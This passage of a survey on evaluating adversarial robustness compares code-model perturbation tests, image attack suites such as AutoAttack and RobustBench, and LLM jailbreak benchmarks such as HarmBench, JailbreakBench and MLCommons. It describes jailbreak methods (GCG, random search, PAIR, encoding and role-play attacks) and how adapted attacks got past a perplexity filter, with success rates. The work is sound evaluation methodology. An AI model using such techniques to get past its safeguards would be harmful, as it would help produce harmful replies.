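CodeGen 16B has the highest Robust Pass in every row, but the other measures can rank the models differently. For docstrings, its Robust Relative is 35.4%, worse than GPT-J's 11.0%. GPT-J solved few problems to begin with, so few of its answers could change from right to wrong. A model that never solved anything would score 0%, the best possible result. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three measures.

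They conclude that models are most sensitive to syntax changes, but on HumanEval nearly all of that effect comes from dead code. Dead code cut CodeGen 16B's score to 15.9%, the same as all six syntax changes together, while each of the other five left it at 47% or higher. In one case, the dead code was a loop that never runs, containing `return ret`, inserted right where the model had to continue. The model added only a blank line, perhaps because the function looked finished.

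These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o, which Hossen and Hei tested, solved about three times as many of the unaltered HumanEval problems as CodeGen 16B.

### What random draws miss

If a tenth of the permitted changes to a prompt make a model fail, five randomly chosen changes have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one that causes a failure. If only one change in a thousand does, the chance is 0.5%, and a tester would need to try about 3,000 random changes for a 95% chance of finding one.

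For a given problem and number of draws, this probability depends only on the share of changes that defeat the model, not on how useful its gradients are. That makes scores easier to compare than those from separate attacks. But this share differs from robust accuracy, and the two can rank models in opposite orders.

Suppose model A fails on one in a thousand permitted changes to every problem. Model B fails on a tenth of the changes to half the problems and on none for the other half. With five draws per problem, A scores about 99.5% and B about 80%. Yet A's robust accuracy is 0% and B's is 50%, because A fails on at least one permitted change to every problem, while B does so for only half of them. A is better for a programmer who makes ordinary typos, but B is better against an attacker who can search thoroughly.

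Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied the same code changes with random names and with names chosen by gradient to measure how much random choices can miss. Renaming a parameter at random lowered the F1 scores of seq2seq and code2seq by 0.3 points each. Gradient-chosen names lowered seq2seq's score by 3.0 points and code2seq's by 4.7. Random renaming alone would have made the two networks look equally sensitive to this change and understated the damage at least tenfold.

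### More languages and newer models

*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) adapts ReCode's rules to Java, C++ and JavaScript. It also raises the average number of unit tests per problem from about seven to over 700, which exposed wrong programs that had passed the original tests.

The table gives Robust Drop for two sizes of CodeGen with the original unit tests.

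| Changes to | Model | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | CodeGen 2B | 45% | 43% | 59% |
| Docstring | CodeGen 6B | 68% | 44% | 65% |
| Syntax | CodeGen 2B | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Syntax | CodeGen 6B | 46% | 58% | 47% |

Rabbi and colleagues call C++ the most fragile language and Java the most resilient. That fits the syntax results for the larger CodeGen model, but C++ lost the smallest share under docstring changes. The larger model was often no more robust than the smaller one, although some of these comparisons are based on few solved problems. CodeGen 6B solved 16% of the original Java problems, or about 26 of 164, so a few problems can change its Robust Drop considerably. Robust Drop also depends on the strict scoring rule. Requiring only three correct versions out of five shrinks CodeGen 6B's docstring drop in Java from 68% to 22%.

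*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) repeated ReCode's tests and added Llama 3 and CodeLlama. Changes to individual words lowered performance the most, and changes to whole sentences the least. Llama 3, a general model, was sometimes more robust than CodeLlama, which specialises in code.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) includes results for much stronger models. The researchers asked 14 models to predict what short Python functions return. They changed the code's syntax with four of the usual rules, such as swapping loops and adding dead code. In a separate test, they renamed variables with names drawn at random from 50 large Python projects, so no model influenced the choice. The table gives average accuracy for four of the models.

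| Model | Original code | Syntax changed | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score the same on the original code but differ by about 20 points on the altered versions. High accuracy on a standard benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, even to simple changes.

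In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 54 real bugs, randomly altering the surrounding software. Each agent combined one of four models with one of two scaffolds, mini-SWE agent or OpenCode, which let the model read files and run commands. Each agent tried to fix each bug 20 times in the original software and once in each of 20 altered copies.

The researchers compared average success rates instead of requiring success on every copy, because an agent's results vary even when nothing changes. An agent that fixes a bug on 90% of attempts would succeed 20 times in a row only 12% of the time.

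Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, but only six of the drops were statistically significant. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three bugs accounted for about two thirds of it.

The models' ranking changed with the scaffold. On the other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost the least of any model in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the most in OpenCode (5.5 points). Mahmud and colleagues describe such results as lower bounds on the harm these changes can do, since an attacker who used the agents' responses could do more.

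### What still depends on a model

Even random tests can depend on a model, because testers often use one to write the changes. One of ReCode's three renaming rules uses the name that CodeBERT predicts is most likely in context. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, also takes its new names from a language model. *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (2025) includes 12,834 altered HumanEval prompts, about a quarter of them written by GPT-4o. A model with similar training data might handle such names and phrasing unusually well. The effect is probably smaller than when testers select a model's failures, because the helper model generates suggestions without checking whether they cause errors.

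The source of the names seems to affect the results. In ReCode, InCoder 6B's score fell from 32.3% to 28.7% with CodeBERT's names and to 15.2% with random strings, while CodeGen 16B's fell from 54.9% to 51.8% and 47.0%, respectively. InCoder therefore looks much more fragile than CodeGen with random strings, but about equally robust with CodeBERT's names. Part of the difference may arise because the random rule draws five names, any of which can cause a failure, while the CodeBERT rule apparently always picks the same name.

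Testers may also adjust the rules after seeing how models respond. ReCode uses five versions of each prompt, a number chosen after experiments with CodeGen 16B, one of the models it ranks. Mahmud and colleagues used decoys, which are pieces of dead code containing words from the bug report. They limited how many files could contain decoys because agents often noticed large numbers of them and restored the original software. Each model also selected the decoy words for its own agent, so the models did not all receive the same test.

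Models given the same text don't necessarily process the same tokens. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that ReCode's format changes severely hurt a model with an ordinary tokeniser, while models that read raw bytes did as well as before or better. The models do differ in robustness to formatting, but this may be weak evidence of how well each one understands code.

Public tests can also enter training data. When Spiess and colleagues kept the original functions but gave them new inputs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 79.6%. When they then told the model to track types and errors, it scored about 76% on both the original and the new inputs. These results are consistent with the model having memorised the published answers and recalling them only when the question appeared in its familiar form, but Spiess and colleagues did not test this explanation.

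Model developers can train on a test's rules for altering prompts as well as on its questions. *ReCode* suggests using its altered prompts as training data, and *SemRep* (2026) describes a model trained on code changes that preserve behaviour and then tested with ReCode's kinds of change. As with adversarial training, the gains may not extend to other kinds of change. Testers can draw new random versions so that memorised prompts don't help, but a model trained on the same rules still has an advantage.

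## Standard attack suites, matched budgets and reporting rules

Random changes miss rare failures, and a guided search may find most of one model's failures but few of another's. Testers can depend less on any one search by running several different attacks on every model and counting an item as failed if at least one of them succeeds. The result is the union of the failures that the attacks find. In this made-up test of 100 items, two attacks disagree about which model is weaker:

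| Items failed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 40 | 30 |
| Attack 2 | 25 | 35 |
| Average of the two attacks | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Union of the two attacks | 40 | 55 |

On A, attack 2 defeats only items that attack 1 also defeats, so together they defeat 40. On B, the two attacks share only 10 items, so together they defeat 30 + 35 − 10 = 55. B therefore fails on at least 55 items and A on at least 40, even though their averages across the two attacks are equal. Another attack could still find more failures on A, so this doesn't prove that B is less robust. But if the judge makes no mistakes, adding an attack can never move the combined result further from the true failure rate.

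### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks on image classifiers into a suite called AutoAttack. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. All the settings are fixed in advance, so testers don't have to tune them.

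The two versions of gradient descent use different losses, which guards against one cause of gradient masking. Suppose a classifier gives three labels the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is right. The usual loss, −ln p, is about 0.14. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but p is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss and its gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative is

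loss = −(score of the right label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

This gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 with either set of scores. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at particular wrong labels.

The table shows the accuracy left under each attack for two defended classifiers, one by Atzmon and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues.

| Attack | Atzmon's model | Xiao's model |
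|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Gradient descent, usual loss | 79.7% | 40.0% |
| Gradient descent, new loss | 41.2% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 40.7% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Union of all four | 40.2% | 18.5% |
| Developers' own test | 43.2% | 52.4% |

FAB failed on every image for Xiao's model, so a tester who used only FAB would have called that model almost twice as robust as Atzmon's. Atzmon's model is the more robust of the two under Square Attack, and also when an image counts as defeated if any attack in the suite succeeds on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models. Accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for all but one of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

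*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard of more than 120 entries. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop for every input, because these features often block standard attacks without making the model more robust. The researchers accept that this may bias the leaderboard by leaving out any defence of these kinds that does work. A chat model that samples its replies would be excluded for making random choices.

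AutoAttack can still miss failures on the models that qualify. It therefore prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached, a possible sign of gradient masking. Xiao's model triggered the warning, and running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered its accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. The leaderboard lists both AutoAttack's result and the lowest accuracy any attack has reached, and the researchers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

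Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a method for assembling attack suites automatically.

### Scoring attacks against the best known result

A union can also serve as a yardstick for the attacks themselves. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, took, for each image, the smallest change with which any of their attacks had fooled the model. They then plotted the accuracy left as the permitted size of change grows, once for these pooled results and once for each attack. An attack's score on one model is

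optimality = (c·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (c·ε₀ − area under the pooled curve)

Here c is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the size of change at which the pooled accuracy reaches zero.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then c is 1, ε₀ is 4, and the area under the pooled curve is the average of the four sizes, 2.5. Suppose an attack finds changes of sizes 1, 3 and 4 for the first three images and fails on the fourth. The failure counts as 4, so the attack's area is 3 and its score is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 67%.

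Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. No attack averaged 100% across all the models, so each missed something that another found.

An equal budget can still disadvantage an attack because of its default settings. Cinà and colleagues found that one library's version of a strong attack scored far worse than the original. The library's version restarts five times by default, while the original starts once, and the restarts used up the passes before the attack had tried smaller changes.

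AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks on images, and text has no single measure for the size of a change. A cruder version of its method still works for text, which divides the number of failures each attack finds by the number found by at least one attack. In the opening example, attack 1 found all 40 of A's known failures but only 30 of B's 55. This suggests that attack 1 suits A better, although both models may have failures that neither attack found.

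### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

A suite for chat models needs a standard judge as well as standard attacks. *HarmBench* applied 18 attacks to 33 models and used a trained classifier to judge the replies. *JailbreakBench* (2024) instead accepts any attack, including transfer and adaptive ones, and scores them all by the same measures. It also archives the prompts the attacks produce so that others can check the results.

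| Suite | The same for every model | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Images, permitted size of change, four attacks and their settings | Training method and data, extra adaptive attacks |
| HarmBench | Requests, attacks, judge | Effort per attack, since each keeps its own stopping rule |
| JailbreakBench | Requests, rules on access, judge, evaluation settings | The attack, its effort and its tuning |

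Scores from the two chat-model suites aren't comparable, even for the same replies, because the suites use different judges. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had two people label 2,000 replies and compared several judges with those labels. HarmBench's classifier missed 18% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. JailbreakBench's judge missed 42% and wrongly flagged 3%. If 50 of 100 replies were harmful, the measured success rate would be about 43% with HarmBench's classifier and about 31% with JailbreakBench's judge.

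Naming the suite doesn't fully identify the requests, because researchers often use only part of it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists four types of request in HarmBench, including requests about copyright and requests that place the harmful aim in a realistic context, which makes attacks succeed more often. Boreiko and colleagues used 300 HarmBench requests and left out the ones about copyright.

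### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open models for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They first sent each model 264 plain harmful requests and then sent versions of the same requests altered by attacks. The results cover 11 attacks, because the judge could not handle a twelfth. The main measure is the resilience gap:

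resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

Under attack, the average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had an average increase of about 21 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it.

Maple and colleagues suggest that the negative gaps may arise because a model recognises the form of a jailbreak and refuses, because it fails to understand the altered request, or because the judge misreads an unusual reply. When an attack encodes the request, a model that can't decode it looks safe only because it doesn't understand what was asked. The average success rate was below 15% for attacks that rely on encoding and 35.7% for role-play and templates.

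The gap can also mislead when it is reported without the two rates behind it. A model whose rate of unsafe replies rises from 30% to 32% has a gap of 2 points, and one whose rate rises from 2% to 12% has a gap of 10 points, although the first model is much less safe in both conditions.

These figures are averages over the 11 attacks, so they understate what someone who tried all of them could achieve. But counting a success whenever the judge marks any of the attacks successful would also include more of the judge's false positives, as repeated sampling does.

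The researchers took known attacks from eight categories and, using about 15 development prompts, chose the settings for each that worked best on three models. They meant to exclude from the test any model used to build or tune an attack, because the attacks would work unusually well on it. But they mistakenly included Qwen2.5-7B, which was one of the three tuning models and also helped write the prompts for one attack, and noticed only after running the test. They calculate that removing that attack could lower Qwen's rate of unsafe replies under attack by at most a tenth of its share of safe ones. This limit accounts only for that attack, and the settings of all the others were also partly tuned on Qwen.

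Tuning also used older relatives of three other tested models: Gemma 3N E4B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had negative gaps, so any disadvantage they inherited was too small to dominate their results. Gemma 3N's gap was not negative, so an inherited disadvantage could have made it look less robust than it is.

On a calibration set of 859 replies, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would be expected to flag at least 37.9% of replies in the main test, even if every reply were safe. It flagged only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without. The judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the safe replies in the main test, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores.

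### Matching effort

Testers can match attacks by the number of queries, by time or by arithmetic operations, and each measure favours something different.

| Measure | Most useful for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Hosted models that limit or charge for requests | The size of the model, and work done by the attacker's own models |
| Time | Someone with a particular machine | Differences in hardware and in the efficiency of the code |
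| Operations | Comparing attacks run on different machines | Larger models cost more to run even if they are no harder to defeat |

*AdversariaLLM* describes a toolbox that records all three and separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling replies to it. Nearly all of the effort in GCG goes into the search, while in Best-of-N nearly all of it goes into sampling.

Reporting the computation used to find an attack prompt separately from the computation used per success is more informative than reporting a single total, because the attack that needs less in total can depend on how many successes the tester wants. Suppose one attack needs 1,000 units of computation to find a prompt that then works half the time, at one unit per reply. Another needs no search but succeeds once in 500 replies, also at one unit each. For one harmful reply, the first attack needs about 1,002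 units and the second about 500. For ten harmful replies to the same request, they need about 1,020 and 5,000. Risk-compute curves, which plot success against operations, also avoid the need to choose a single budget.

Even with the same budget, the software used to run the model can change its replies. Testers often batch prompts of different lengths to save time. With greedy decoding on Llama 3.1 8B, a standard implementation of batching gave the same 256-token reply as running the prompt alone in only 19% of cases, compared with 71% for the toolbox's own version.

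### Limiting unusual prompts without consulting the model

Image suites also limit how much an attack can change the input, while chat-model suites usually don't. Some researchers limit how unusual a prompt can be by capping its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. If they compute perplexity with the model under test, the set of allowed prompts depends on the model.

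Boreiko and colleagues instead used counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. The probability of token b after token a is roughly

P(b after a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

The perplexity of a run of eight tokens is the geometric mean of 1/P over its seven adjacent pairs, where P is the pair's probability. A prompt is allowed if every such run has a perplexity below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of normal text meets. For example, three pairs with a probability of one in ten million and four with a probability of one in 100 give a perplexity of about 14,000, which is within the limit. Four of the rarer pairs and three of the more common ones give about 72,000, so the prompt would be rejected.

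The filter stopped nearly all prompts from the original versions of GCG and of the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues. The researchers then adapted each attack to search only among prompts that pass the filter. Averaged over ten models, random search succeeded on 89% of requests without the filter and 82% with it, while GCG succeeded on 28% without it and 24% with it. A tester who ran only the original attacks would have concluded that the filter was an almost complete defence.

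The table gives success rates for adapted attacks on four of the models.

| Model | GCG | Random search | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24% | 63% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 96% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemma-7B | 14% | 45% | 15% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30% | 91% | 50% | 27% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks the most robust of the four under GCG and the least robust under random search. Using the same filter therefore doesn't make the searches equally thorough, even though the allowed set is the same.

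Using 50 requests, Boreiko and colleagues also tried a filter based on Llama-2-7B's own probabilities. Random search succeeded 62% of the time with either filter, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation with the Llama-2-7B filter. With a smaller compute budget, that filter could have looked safer only because the search needed more computation.

The common filter is biased towards English because the researchers built it from mostly English text, which they split with Llama 2's tokeniser. It rejected 0.3% of the plain requests in English, 29% of their German translations and 69% of their Finnish translations.

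### Identical attacks or tuned attacks

Running the same attack on every model keeps the procedure constant, but the attack may find a larger share of one model's failures than another's. Tuning an attack to each model usually finds more failures, but the scores then also depend on who did the tuning and how long they spent. Boreiko and colleagues tried several adaptations of each attack and kept the best. They chose the final version of random search after talking to its developers, and another team might not have had that help.

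If the judge is right, a more skilled attack can't create false failures and only tightens the bound for the model being attacked. The 30 restarts on Xiao's model gave a better estimate for that model, but Atzmon's model was not attacked the same way and might also have lost accuracy. Leaving out the new result would have been worse, because it would have kept a figure that everyone knew was wrong.

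RobustBench's two columns seem the best available compromise. Readers can compare models by their accuracy on the standard suite, which is the same test for every model, and use the lowest known accuracy to decide how far to trust a particular model. If the two columns rank two models differently, it is unclear which is more robust.

MLCommons tunes its attacks on three models and tests others. This treats the tested models alike but probably weakens the attacks on models unlike those three. Testers could also tune separately for each model, using the same amount of computation and the same development requests. AI agents make that practical, but equal effort doesn't guarantee an equally good search. In *Claudini*, for example, the agent got weak results on Llama-2-7B.

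### What to report

No suite removes all these differences, so readers need enough detail to see which ones remain. Judge errors are among the easiest to overlook. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested models that use external tools and scored the same six attacks in two ways, by checking the recorded events and by asking a judge model. The judge gave higher success rates for all four models, by 3.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13.3 for Grok 4.3. With 30 trials per model, those gaps are only one trial and four trials, which is weak evidence that the gap depends on the model. In a larger comparison of 1,892 trials, two judge models agreed 84.2% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.49 to 0.81 depending on the model under test.

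Percentages can also look precise when the sample is small. In the MLCommons results, the baseline rate of unsafe replies to requests about violent crime is 1.56%, which is three of 192 replies (24 requests to each of eight models).

A report of a robustness score should therefore state at least the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether the attack used weights, probabilities or only text, and which system prompt and filters were in place |
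| Source model | Every model used to find, select or tune the failing inputs, and any close relatives among the models under test |
| Allowed set | The exact rules for changing an input, and whether they depend on the model under test |
| Tuning effort | The settings tried for each model, the development items used, and the time or computation spent |
| Budget | Queries, time and operations, with search and sampling counted separately |
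| Attempts | The number of attacks, restarts and replies per item, and whether one success is enough |
| Judge errors by model | The shares of harmful replies missed and harmless replies flagged, checked against people's labels for each model |
| Uncertainty | The number of items, the variation between repeated runs, and a confidence interval for the difference between models on the same items |
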